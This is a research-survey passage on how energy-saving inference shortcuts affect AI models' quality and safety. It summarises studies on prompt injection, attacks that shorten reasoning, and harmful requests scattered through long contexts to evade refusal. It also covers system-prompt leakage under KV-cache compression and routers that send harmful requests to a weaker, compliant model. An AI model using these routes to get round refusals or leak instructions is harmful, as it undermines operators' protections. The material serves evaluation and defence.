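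In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020) used measurements from 32 on-chip memory arrays, in which the error rate rose exponentially as the voltage fell below the lowest error-free level. If a network could tolerate errors in 1% of bits, the voltage could be lowered enough to cut the energy used for memory access by about 30%. At that error rate, about 8% of 8-bit weights contain at least one wrong bit.

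A flipped bit can change a weight far more than rounding does. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, and the chip stores each as a whole number from −127 to 127. A weight of 0.137 is stored as 17, which represents 0.134. If the lowest bit flips, 17 becomes 16, or 0.126. If the highest bit flips, it becomes −111, or −0.874. Common error-correcting memory can repair only one wrong bit in each 64-bit word, and at a bit error rate of 1%, 13.5% of words contain two or more.

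Stutz and colleagues therefore train the network to work despite the errors:

1. The software rounds the current weights to 8 or 4 bits.
2. It flips bits at random at the chosen rate.
3. It runs the training images through the damaged network and measures the error.
4. It uses that error to adjust the original, undamaged weights.

The bit flips change at every training step, so the network cannot adapt to one chip's error pattern. Networks trained on the measured errors of a particular chip failed on other chips and at other voltages, while networks trained on random errors worked across chips and voltages. Stutz and colleagues also kept every weight within a narrow range during training. This forced the network to rely on many weights, so an error in any one of them mattered less. Networks are easy to prune in the opposite case, when they rely on only a few weights.

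On small colour photographs, the method allowed energy savings of about 20% with 8-bit weights while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy, and 30% with 4-bit weights while losing less than 2.5 points. The savings apply to memory access, not to the whole chip, and are in addition to what the lower precision saves. An extended version of the paper, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021), reduced the accuracy losses to 0.8 and 2 points. It also covered attackers who choose which bits to flip. With up to 320 chosen flips, an unprotected network misclassified more than 90% of the images, no better than guessing among ten classes. Training against such flips cut the error to 26.2%.

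### Arithmetic errors at low voltage

Low voltage also slows the arithmetic circuits. If the clock does not slow too, a circuit may pass on a result before it has finished calculating. Maras, Chaidos and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization*, using a design for a 2-nanometre chip with 1,024 multiplying units. At 0.7 volts, the chip ran at about 2 gigahertz and drew 254 milliwatts. At 0.5 volts, it had to slow to 1 gigahertz to avoid errors and drew about 90 milliwatts. Each job then took twice as long, so the energy per job fell by only about 30%.

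At a faster clock speed, errors appeared in the highest bits of the running totals because carried digits take longest to reach them. When Maras and colleagues inserted these errors into ResNet-50, its accuracy fell to 0%, even when only one of the 1,024 units had errors. Using 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers did not make the errors less likely.

Smaller numbers did make the errors avoidable. If the totals never need the highest bits, the chip can ignore those bits. To guarantee that a total fits into *P* bits when the inputs have *N* bits, the training keeps the sum of a neuron's weights, ignoring their signs, below a limit:

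sum of |*w*| ≤ (2^*P* − 2)/(2^*N* − 1)

Here the weights are whole numbers, as the chip stores them, and the formula assumes that they average zero. With 14 reliable bits, the limit is 64 for 8-bit inputs and 1,092 for 4-bit inputs. A limit of 64 would force most weights in a large layer to zero, so lower precision makes it much easier to run the chip at low voltage. The number of reliable bits depends on the clock:

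| Clock at 0.5 V | Reliable bits | Energy × time, relative to 0.7 V |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 GHz | 24 | 1.45 |
| 1.4 GHz | 19 | 0.99 |
| 1.8 GHz | 14 | 0.63 |
| 2.0 GHz | 11 | 0.49 |

Maras and colleagues chose the precision and clock speed for each layer separately, pruned some weights and retrained the layers that exceeded the limit. Across three image classifiers and a small language model, this cut energy use by an average of 39% compared with running at 0.7 volts. The image classifiers lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. But the language model needed more bits, so many of its layers ran at a slower clock speed. Its energy use fell by 37%, but its energy-delay product (energy multiplied by running time) fell by only 17%, so it took about 30% longer to run. All these figures come from simulations, and a manufactured chip may have other errors.

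### Faults in networks trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training can make a network more vulnerable to faults. Dangarikar and Merkel trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, some of them with adversarial training, and then set randomly chosen weights to zero to imitate defective memory cells. Above a fault rate of about 20%, the adversarially trained networks lost accuracy noticeably faster than the others. An operator who chose an adversarially trained network for safety could therefore lose part of the benefit by running it on unreliable hardware.

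Dangarikar and Merkel expected pruning to make the faults worse, since each remaining weight matters more. They found no consistent effect. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images for networks with adversarial training, averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Weights pruned | No faults | 40% of remaining weights faulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 70.4% ± 31.1 |
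| 40% | 98.3% | 93.6% ± 1.4 |
| 80% | 98.3% | 72.4% ± 17.0 |

The network with 40% of its weights pruned seems to withstand faults best, but the runs differ so much that the ranking is uncertain. Which weights fail evidently matters as much as how many, so a test with a single fault pattern could make the same network look either safe or useless. The faults were also mild. Setting a weight of 0.137 to zero changes it by 0.137, whereas flipping its highest bit, as in the earlier example, changes it by about 1. The result therefore does not show that pruned networks would tolerate the bit errors that undervolting causes.

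## Shorter reasoning, trimmed history and cheaper models

An operator can also save energy by giving the model less work per request. Halving the number of tokens in an answer, for example, roughly halves the decode time and energy. One way to do this is to lower the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The table shows what each of the common methods removes:

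| Saving | What is lost |
|---|---|
| Lower reasoning effort | Intermediate steps, including second looks at a calculation or at whether a request is harmful |
| Terse answers | Plans and working that the model could have used in later steps |
| Deleted or compressed history | Earlier instructions and the reasons for earlier decisions |
| Routing to a smaller model | The larger model's knowledge and its safety training |

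### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes of this kind to Claude Code, its programming agent, and had to reverse or repair all of them. It explained what went wrong in an April 23 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, its model Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks and avoided the longest delays. Anthropic misjudged how much the worse results would matter to users, who soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. They could select a higher effort, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic restored high effort as the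 default on April 7.

The second change, on March 26, affected the conversation history. If a user is inactive for long enough, Anthropic's servers drop the cached conversation and must reprocess all of it when the user returns. Anthropic wanted to reduce this processing by deleting Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, a bug deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The history still contained Claude's code edits but not its reasons for making them, so Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

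The bug also counteracted the intended saving. A server can reuse a cache only up to the point where the new conversation differs from the stored one. If a user adds 500 tokens to a 100,000-token conversation and the cache matches, the GPU processes only those 500. If the program has deleted a passage halfway through the conversation, the GPU has to process about 50,000, or 100 times as many. Anthropic confirms that the deletions caused cache misses and believes they explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. It gives no energy figures, but the repeated processing must have used extra energy.

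Code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the program all missed this bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One was an internal test of how the servers queue messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

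The third change, on April 16, was a word limit. Anthropic was releasing Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the limit for several weeks and found no loss on the evaluations it chose. During the later investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on April 20. Anthropic adds that the limit hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the instructions, so the drop may have been another interaction effect.

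The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first struggled to tell this apart from normal variation in feedback. The changes did not affect the models or the system that serves them, so an evaluator who tested the models directly, without Claude Code, would have found nothing wrong. In August and September 2025, by contrast, faults in the serving system degraded Claude's answers.

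Outside evidence on the size of the decline is weak. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the head of one security company measured a 47% drop in code quality. That figure combines defects, security problems and completion rates, so it can't be compared with the 3% drop on a single evaluation. Nolan also describes suspicions that Anthropic was rationing computing capacity. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure but denied ever degrading its models on purpose. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions, have more staff use the public version and release risky changes gradually.

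### Reasoning length and resistance to attack

Anthropic's account concerns code quality. The evidence is mixed on whether shorter reasoning also makes a model easier to attack.

An early OpenAI study, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025), tested the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. In one test, the models had to solve arithmetic problems while ignoring a marked passage, which an attacker filled with text meant to make them answer 42 or add 1 to the correct result. In another, they looked up facts on a web page that contained instructions to output a particular word. Attacks succeeded less often when the models used more computation for reasoning, and in many tests the success rate approached zero. The models had received no training against these attacks.

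Extra reasoning did not reliably help when attackers asked for harmful information. They often found wording that left it unclear whether an answer would break the rules. More reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, but it does not settle what an ambiguous rule means. Zaremba and colleagues also devised an attack meant to make the model reason less. An operator who lowers the reasoning effort may give attackers a similar advantage.

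Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning can make smaller open models more robust too. But when the intermediate reasoning was accessible, more computation consistently made them less robust, probably because longer reasoning contains more text in which harmful or secret material can appear. Shortening the reasoning can therefore improve security when the operator shows it to users, and weaken security when the operator hides it.

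The largest losses from low effort come from requests whose harmful purpose is not stated. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, spread the parts of a harmful request through a text, so that the model had to combine them before it could recognise the purpose. They tested two open models from OpenAI at three effort levels. The table shows the share of replies that an AI judge did not rate as fully serving the harmful purpose:

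| Model and length of surrounding text | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b, none | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-oss-120b, 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| GPT-oss-20b, 16,000 tokens | 7% | 60% | 76% |

GPT-oss-20b wrote an average of 311 characters of reasoning at low effort, about 92% less than the 3,884 it wrote at high effort. The share of safe replies was 7% at low effort, down from 76% at high effort. The model's reasoning suggests that this happened because it missed the harm more often. It put the parts together without recognising the harm in 72.7% of cases at low effort, compared with 13.0% at high effort.

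Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found much smaller effects. They gave 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts to four open models, including GPT-oss-20b. Each model answered every prompt 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without, and they compared the majority decisions to comply or refuse. Reasoning left 70% to 97% of these decisions unchanged, depending on the model and the type of prompt. No model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With reasoning, three models tended to comply more often with both kinds, while GPT-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both.

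The decision to refuse also seemed to form early. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity at the first reasoning token predicted the final decision with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. The last four-fifths of the reasoning rarely changed the outcome. On prompts like these, an operator could probably shorten the reasoning considerably without changing most refusals.

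The two studies probably got different results because they used different prompts. Fu and colleagues hid the purpose of their requests, so the model had to reason to find it. The loss at low reasoning effort was much smaller when no other text surrounded the parts of the request. Some of the improvement they measured may also come from the model refusing more often in general. Their effort comparison can't rule this out because it covers only harmful requests, and Ri and colleagues saw such a shift in GPT-oss-20b. Operators whose models read long documents have more reason to worry about low effort than those whose users ask short, direct questions.

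The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. *RAPO* (2026) found that models spent a larger share of their reasoning on safety when they refused than when a jailbreak succeeded, and that this share fell as attacks became more complex. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust. If so, shortening reasoning would reduce robustness most in well-protected models, and poorly protected models would gain little from reasoning longer.

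### When delay causes the harm

More reasoning can make behaviour less safe if the situation changes while the model is thinking. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *RT-Safe*, had eight models that process images and text steer an agent through a simulated city, in which pedestrians and vehicles kept moving during the reasoning. Each model tried 36 routes in the heaviest traffic, first at its provider's default effort and then at a higher one:

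| Average over eight models | Default effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| Trips that reached the destination | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Collisions per trip while acting | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Collisions per trip while reasoning | 34.3 | 56.1 |

Higher reasoning effort slightly reduced collisions during actions, but the longer delays caused far more collisions than the better decisions prevented. For Anthropic's Fable, moving from medium to higher effort increased response time from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds, while progress per decision rose only from 1.69 to 1.88 metres. In this setting, less reasoning would save energy and improve safety.

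The simulation probably exaggerates the danger for real robots, which can have a separate, faster controller that reacts to obstacles while the main model is still reasoning. The models were also far from safe at default effort, with only 0.7% of trips free of collisions, hazards and traffic violations. But the direction of the effect is clear, and it would not have shown up in an evaluation that paused the simulated world during reasoning.

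### Fewer answers when the GPU is busy

Some systems generate several answers to the same question and return the most common one. *ATEST* (Kashaniyan and Jannesari, 2026) measured the energy this takes on an A100 GPU shared with other jobs. Generating four answers to a school mathematics question took 121.7 joules when the GPU was otherwise idle and 455.6 joules when it was busy. Part of the increase arises because the paper attributed to each query all the energy the GPU used while processing it, including energy used by the other jobs.

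One controller starts with one answer and estimates how much a few more would improve the chance that the leading answer stays in the lead. It generates more only if the improvement justifies the energy they would use at that moment. Under heavy load, it answered 60.0% of the mathematics questions correctly at 175.8 joules per query. An alternative that relied on energy use measured in advance used 206.4 joules per query and answered 44.0% correctly, mainly because it declined 42.4% of the questions to stay within its energy budget.

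The controller's main drawbacks are lower throughput on short tasks and higher tail latency, because it generates answers in several rounds instead of one batch. It also makes accuracy depend on how busy the GPU is. The controller may generate several answers to a question at night but only one to the same question at midday, so a test on an idle GPU could overstate the accuracy users get at peak times.

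### Compressing the KV cache

An operator can evict (delete) entries from the KV cache instead of deleting text from the conversation. Eviction saves memory and speeds up decoding. Operators often evict entries for the system prompt, their instructions at the start of every conversation, because servers reuse its cache for many requests.

Average scores can hide the loss of a single instruction. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five eviction methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each system prompt contained an instruction not to reveal the prompt, followed by task instructions from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as answering in a certain language. They compressed only the system prompt, then made two kinds of request. The first was an ordinary task, which tested whether the model still followed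 the task instructions. The second asked the model to repeat its instructions, and a program measured how much of the original text appeared in the reply.

Both models generally kept following the task instructions with little loss, even when most of the cache was gone. But as compression increased, they began to reveal the system prompt. At the highest levels of compression, leakage fell again because the models had lost the text they would have revealed. A low leakage score at those levels therefore did not mean that the models were following the instruction to keep the prompt secret.

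This happened because most methods removed more of one instruction than the other. StreamingLLM, for example, keeps the first four tokens and the most recent ones. Suppose a system prompt has 60 tokens about secrecy followed by 40 about the task, and the operator keeps half of them. StreamingLLM keeps the first 4 and the last 46, which include all 40 task tokens but only 10 of the 60 secrecy tokens. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the two instructions, the models followed the task instructions much less well.

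One remedy is to keep the same share of each instruction:

*b*₁/*n*₁ = *b*₂/*n*₂

Here *n* is the number of tokens in an instruction and *b* is the number kept. In the example, the server would keep 30 secrecy tokens and 20 task tokens. Chen and colleagues scored this remedy by averaging the gain in task accuracy and the reduction in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average improvement when the methods removed 40% to 70% of the entries:

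| Method | Entries it keeps | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first four and the most recent | 0.220 | 0.183 |
| SnapKV | Those most relevant to the last few tokens | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| TOVA | Those most relevant to the last token | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| H2O | Those that later tokens draw on most | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| K-Norm | Those with the smallest keys | 0.024 | 0.014 |

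The remedy helped StreamingLLM most, while several of the other gains are too small to be certain. Protecting the key words of the secrecy instruction from eviction worked better for Qwen with four of the five methods. Both remedies slow the compression step slightly but hardly affect decoding. The operator must mark where each instruction begins and ends, or which words matter, so a safety rule the operator overlooks would stay unprotected.

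As with quantized weights, the measured effect of cache compression on refusals depends on how researchers count them. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B on 200 harmful requests, keeping only the first four entries and the last 30% of the cache. The share of replies containing typical refusal phrases fell by 17.5 percentage points, but the share flagged by a classifier trained to detect harmful replies did not change. Many of the replies that lost these phrases therefore probably still declined in other words or gave no useful help.

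Other work does report safety losses. *AnchorKV* (2026) found that safety behaviour deteriorated when eviction removed a large share of the cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that storing the cache with fewer bits caused sharp losses in some models. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, did not reveal these losses.

### Sending requests to a cheaper model

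A router is a program that decides which of several models answers a request. It saves money and energy when a small model can answer as well as a large one. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that evaluations of routers usually cover quality, efficiency and cost, and describes manipulation of routers as an emerging concern.

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, added harmful requests to such an evaluation. They tested three routers trained on data about which of two models' answers people or GPT-4 preferred. The routers chose between a strong model, GPT-4o, and a weak one, such as Mistral 7B. The table shows the share of requests that each router sent to the strong model, a proxy for cost:

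| Router | Simple coding questions | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 4% |
| BERT classifier | 100% | 8% |
| Language-model classifier | 92% | 48% |
| Random choice | 57% | 50% |

The routers seem to have reacted to the type of request instead of its difficulty. They sent nearly all the simple coding questions to the expensive model, GPT-4o, although the weak model, Mistral 7B, could have answered them just as well. Two of the routers sent nearly all the harmful requests to Mistral 7B, which complied with every harmful request. GPT-4o refused all the plainly stated ones but complied with 60% when the attacker used persuasion. With the matrix factorisation router, about 96% of plainly stated harmful requests would therefore have received a harmful answer, compared with none if GPT-4o had handled them all.

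These figures come from only 50 harmful requests and from old models. A current small model with better safety training would narrow the gap, but a routed system would still be only as safe as the model that receives the harmful request. Testing only the strongest model would not reveal weaknesses in the others.

An operator could instead train a router to send each request to the model most likely to handle it safely. The benefit may be small when requests differ from those in the training data. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, tested such a router on categories of harmful request that it had not seen in training. They compared it with always using the one model that had been safest on the training categories. With two models to choose from, the router lowered the average rate of harmful replies only from 23.0% to 22.3%. With 44 models, it lowered the rate from 11.3% to 8.2%.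 In most of the sets of models tested, the router sent every request to the model that had been safest on the training categories. Always using the safest model also has a drawback, since the one with the lowest rate of harmful replies refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

Choosing the cheapest router that passes a test also makes it more likely to fail in service. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) set limits on the error rate and on the share of requests a router could leave unanswered, then selected the cheapest router that met both limits on a test sample. On new requests, 32.2% of the selected routers broke at least one limit, by an average of 3.15 percentage points. Cheap routers tend to use weaker models or answer fewer requests, so they are often close to the limits, and some pass the test only by chance.

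Requiring a margin of five percentage points, after allowing for sampling error, cut the failure rate to 0.73%. However, the selected routers cost more to run, and the method approved a router in 86% of cases instead of 92%. A ten-point margin with no allowance for sampling error gave a failure rate of 1.78%.

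## Serving shortcuts that change the model's output

The same model can answer the same prompt differently depending on how the server runs it. Many of these differences are harmless rounding effects. But in August and September 2025, three faults in the system that serves Claude made its answers noticeably worse, and two of those faults came from software meant to generate text faster.

### How batch size changes an answer

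Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds away the rest. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first addition gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,004 again, so the result is 1,000.
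- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the first addition gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

The exact sum is 1,008, so both results are slightly wrong, even though the chip followed its rounding rules both times. Real chips round in binary, and bf16, a 16-bit format that many servers use, keeps the equivalent of only two to three decimal digits.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that a model's answers vary mainly because the batch size changes. The GPU then divides up the work differently, which changes the order of the additions. A common earlier explanation, that a GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

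*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an example of two cores adding up rows of four numbers to illustrate how batch size can change the order of addition. With one row, the cores split it so that neither is idle, and the GPU computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four rows, each core takes whole rows and computes ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. In service, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, which a user cannot see or control.

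These rounding differences rarely change a token. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched decoding with a fixed-order reference on five open models. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was set to zero, so each model always chose the most probable token. Batching changed 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens. In four of the models, the alternative token was always among the top three candidates, so the changes occurred where the model had nearly equal options.

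One changed token can still redirect the rest of the answer, because the model continues from the text it has already written. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in shared batches. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but most diverged almost completely after the first difference. Even a low rate of change affects many long answers. If each token had an independent 0.48% chance of changing, the rate that Chu and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, only about 38% of 200-token answers would stay the same.

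Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. At temperature zero, the model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct.

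### The cost of identical answers

A server can avoid this variation by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a method called batch-invariant inference. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. But a fixed order prevents the GPU from dividing its work in the fastest way for each batch. In a speed test with a smaller Qwen3 model, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the default software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. Improving the attention program cut this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the default.

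Later tests of other software also found large slowdowns. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another widely used serving program, adopted the same approach. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode lowered throughput by 24% to 36% when a server processed large sets of requests. The mode also slows requests that don't need it. With 11 requests in progress, switching it on for one of them cut total output from 931 to 415 tokens a second. For vLLM's batch-invariant mode, Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% on three large models.

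Three methods from 2026 reduce the cost:

- *LLM-42* generates tokens in the usual way and then rechecks them in groups of a fixed size, so that the additions in the check always follow the same order. As in speculative decoding, the server discards everything from the first mismatch onwards. In the test with 11 requests, this kept output at 911 tokens a second.
- *MarginGate* rechecks a token only when the two best candidates have similar scores. On Llama 3.1 8B this meant rechecking 18.6% of tokens, and all the test answers still matched the reference. It added less than half as much delay as rechecking every token. On a small reasoning model whose candidates were more often close, it had to recheck 49.5%.
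- *CoRun* processes each prompt separately and then fills every decode batch with dummy requests up to a fixed size of 256. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

*CoRun* works best when most of the 256 places hold real requests, as in a large evaluation. With only one real request, it became slower than the batch-invariant mode once the batch had more than 64 places. Padding and rechecking add work, so producing identical answers probably takes extra energy as well as time.

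Gond and colleagues expect operators to want identical answers mainly for tests and audits, and to run ordinary traffic without requiring them. This saves time and energy, but the tests then run on a different configuration from the one that serves users.

### Effects on refusals

A changed token could turn a refusal into a harmful answer. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested this on three models with one to three billion weights, in batches of 1 to 32 requests. An automatic scorer labelled each reply, for example as a refusal. Varying the batch size changed 0.51% of the labels on safety prompts and 0.14% on ordinary test questions.

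Most of the apparent changes were scoring errors. A reviewer read 63 of the cases and found a real change in behaviour in only 17. Many of the others were refusals that the model had reworded. After this correction, the estimated rate of real changes was about 0.16%, far below the 3% to 10% of verdicts that changed in Kaya's 8-bit copies, although the two studies used different prompts and models.

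When Kadadekar extended the test to 15 models, safety labels changed no more often than labels on ordinary questions. The rate ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. Models whose wording changed most with batch size also had the most label changes, so an operator can identify sensitive models by comparing their outputs at different batch sizes.

Another experiment confirmed the cause. Kadadekar used an H100 to rerun 55 cases in which the label had seemed to change. The label changed in 22 cases with vLLM's standard software and in none with its batch-invariant mode, which also kept the text the same in every case.

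How much such changes matter depends on their direction. In Kaya's 8-bit copies, changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, so the overall refusal rate hardly moved. But if a new batch size made the model comply with ten of 1,000 harmful requests it had previously refused, and changed no other decision, the refusal rate would fall by one percentage point and the operator would have a systematic shift to correct.

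The evidence on the direction of these changes is mixed. Across the 15 models, 159 labels changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. Such an uneven split would be very unlikely if both directions were equally likely and the changes were independent. But in a separate test of whether the other requests in a batch affect the output, 28 of 31 changes were towards unsafe behaviour. That test found no overall effect, but it could reliably detect only shifts of at least 4.7 percentage points, and requests were confirmed to have shared a batch in only 22% of cases. An operator therefore cannot assume that the changes cancel out for a particular model.

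All of this evidence comes from small models, and one person did the manual review. Kadadekar considers quantization the greater risk and recommends testing it first, then testing refusals at the batch size the service will use.

### Three faults in Claude's service

The faults of August and September 2025 were systematic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how they arose and why the company took weeks to find them.

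The first fault began on August 5, when 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read prompts of up to a million tokens. These servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to them, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

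About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. The system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished applying the fix to all its platforms two weeks later.

The second fault began on August 25 with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to speed up the software sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters.

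The third fault was in the step that picks the next token. Claude chooses at random among the likely candidates and ignores the improbable ones that together make up the last 1% or 0.1% of the probability. To find the likely ones, the server has to sort probabilities spread across many chips. Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly but may make mistakes among the least probable ones. Such mistakes should hardly matter, since the model would rarely choose those tokens.

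An earlier workaround had hidden a fault in this shortcut. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added the workaround. Engineers later traced the problem to a difference in precision. The model computed probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates the software into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Different steps could then produce different results for which token was most probable, and that token could disappear from the list.

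In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote this part of the software to remove the mismatch. It also removed the workaround, because it believed it had fixed the underlying cause. Removing the workaround exposed the separate fault in approximate top-k, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only at certain batch sizes and for certain model configurations. This fault could discard a token far more probable than any other, a more serious error than the swaps between nearly equal candidates that ordinary rounding can cause.

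The error was also hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it had affected Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests.

Anthropic reversed the change and replaced approximate top-k with an exact version. It had chosen the approximation because it was much faster, but found during the investigation that the exact method was no longer as slow as before. It also moved some other operations to 32-bit precision. The company accepted what it calls a minor loss of efficiency, without giving a figure, because it would not compromise on the quality of Claude's answers.

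Anthropic's usual checks, including benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups of users, had missed all three faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one wrong token may not lower a benchmark score. The evaluations were also noisy, and each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users.

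### Testing whether two services run the same model

Outsiders cannot inspect a company's servers, but they can compare the answers. A test has to compare the whole range of answers that each service gives, rather than look for identical text, because answers from honest services also vary.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test:

1. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, about ten times each.
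2. A program counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, and uses this count as a measure of similarity.
3. It calculates the average similarity within the first set of answers, adds the average within the second, and subtracts twice the average between the sets.
4. It compares the result with what chance would produce if both sets came from the same model.

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average. If answers from different sources also match at 12, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If they match at only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6, which suggests that the models or their settings differ. The program can estimate how often chance alone would give a result of 6 by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating each time.

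A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a real difference. With 25 prompts, ten answers to each and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and watermarking (hiding a statistical pattern in the text that identifies its source). The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, as one would expect if that difference rarely affects the text.

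Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Even though they accepted both 16-bit and 32-bit versions as genuine, they found that 11 services gave different output from the weights Meta published. One service's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The test does not show what caused a difference or whether it did any harm. On coding problems, services whose answers differed more also tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate.

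Gao and colleagues' test is less useful when honest services use different settings or when a provider replaces the model for only some requests. When *API-TAIL* (2026), a study by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allowed for a range of legitimate settings, an adapted version of the test had no power to detect a service that answered 10% of 200 requests with a cheaper model.

The study's own method measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers, such as a different temperature, and then counts the answers that remain unusual. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution 33%, 69%, 89% and 100% of the time in the four main tests. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 apparently honest services. But it requires access to the advertised model's weights, and in one setting it never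 detected a substitute model of the same size from the previous generation.

Faults that affect few requests are even harder to detect. When 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, a sample of 200 would have contained fewer than two misrouted requests on average. A sample of the same size from the worst hour would have contained about 32.

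## Safety checks, deadlines and inputs that exhaust computation

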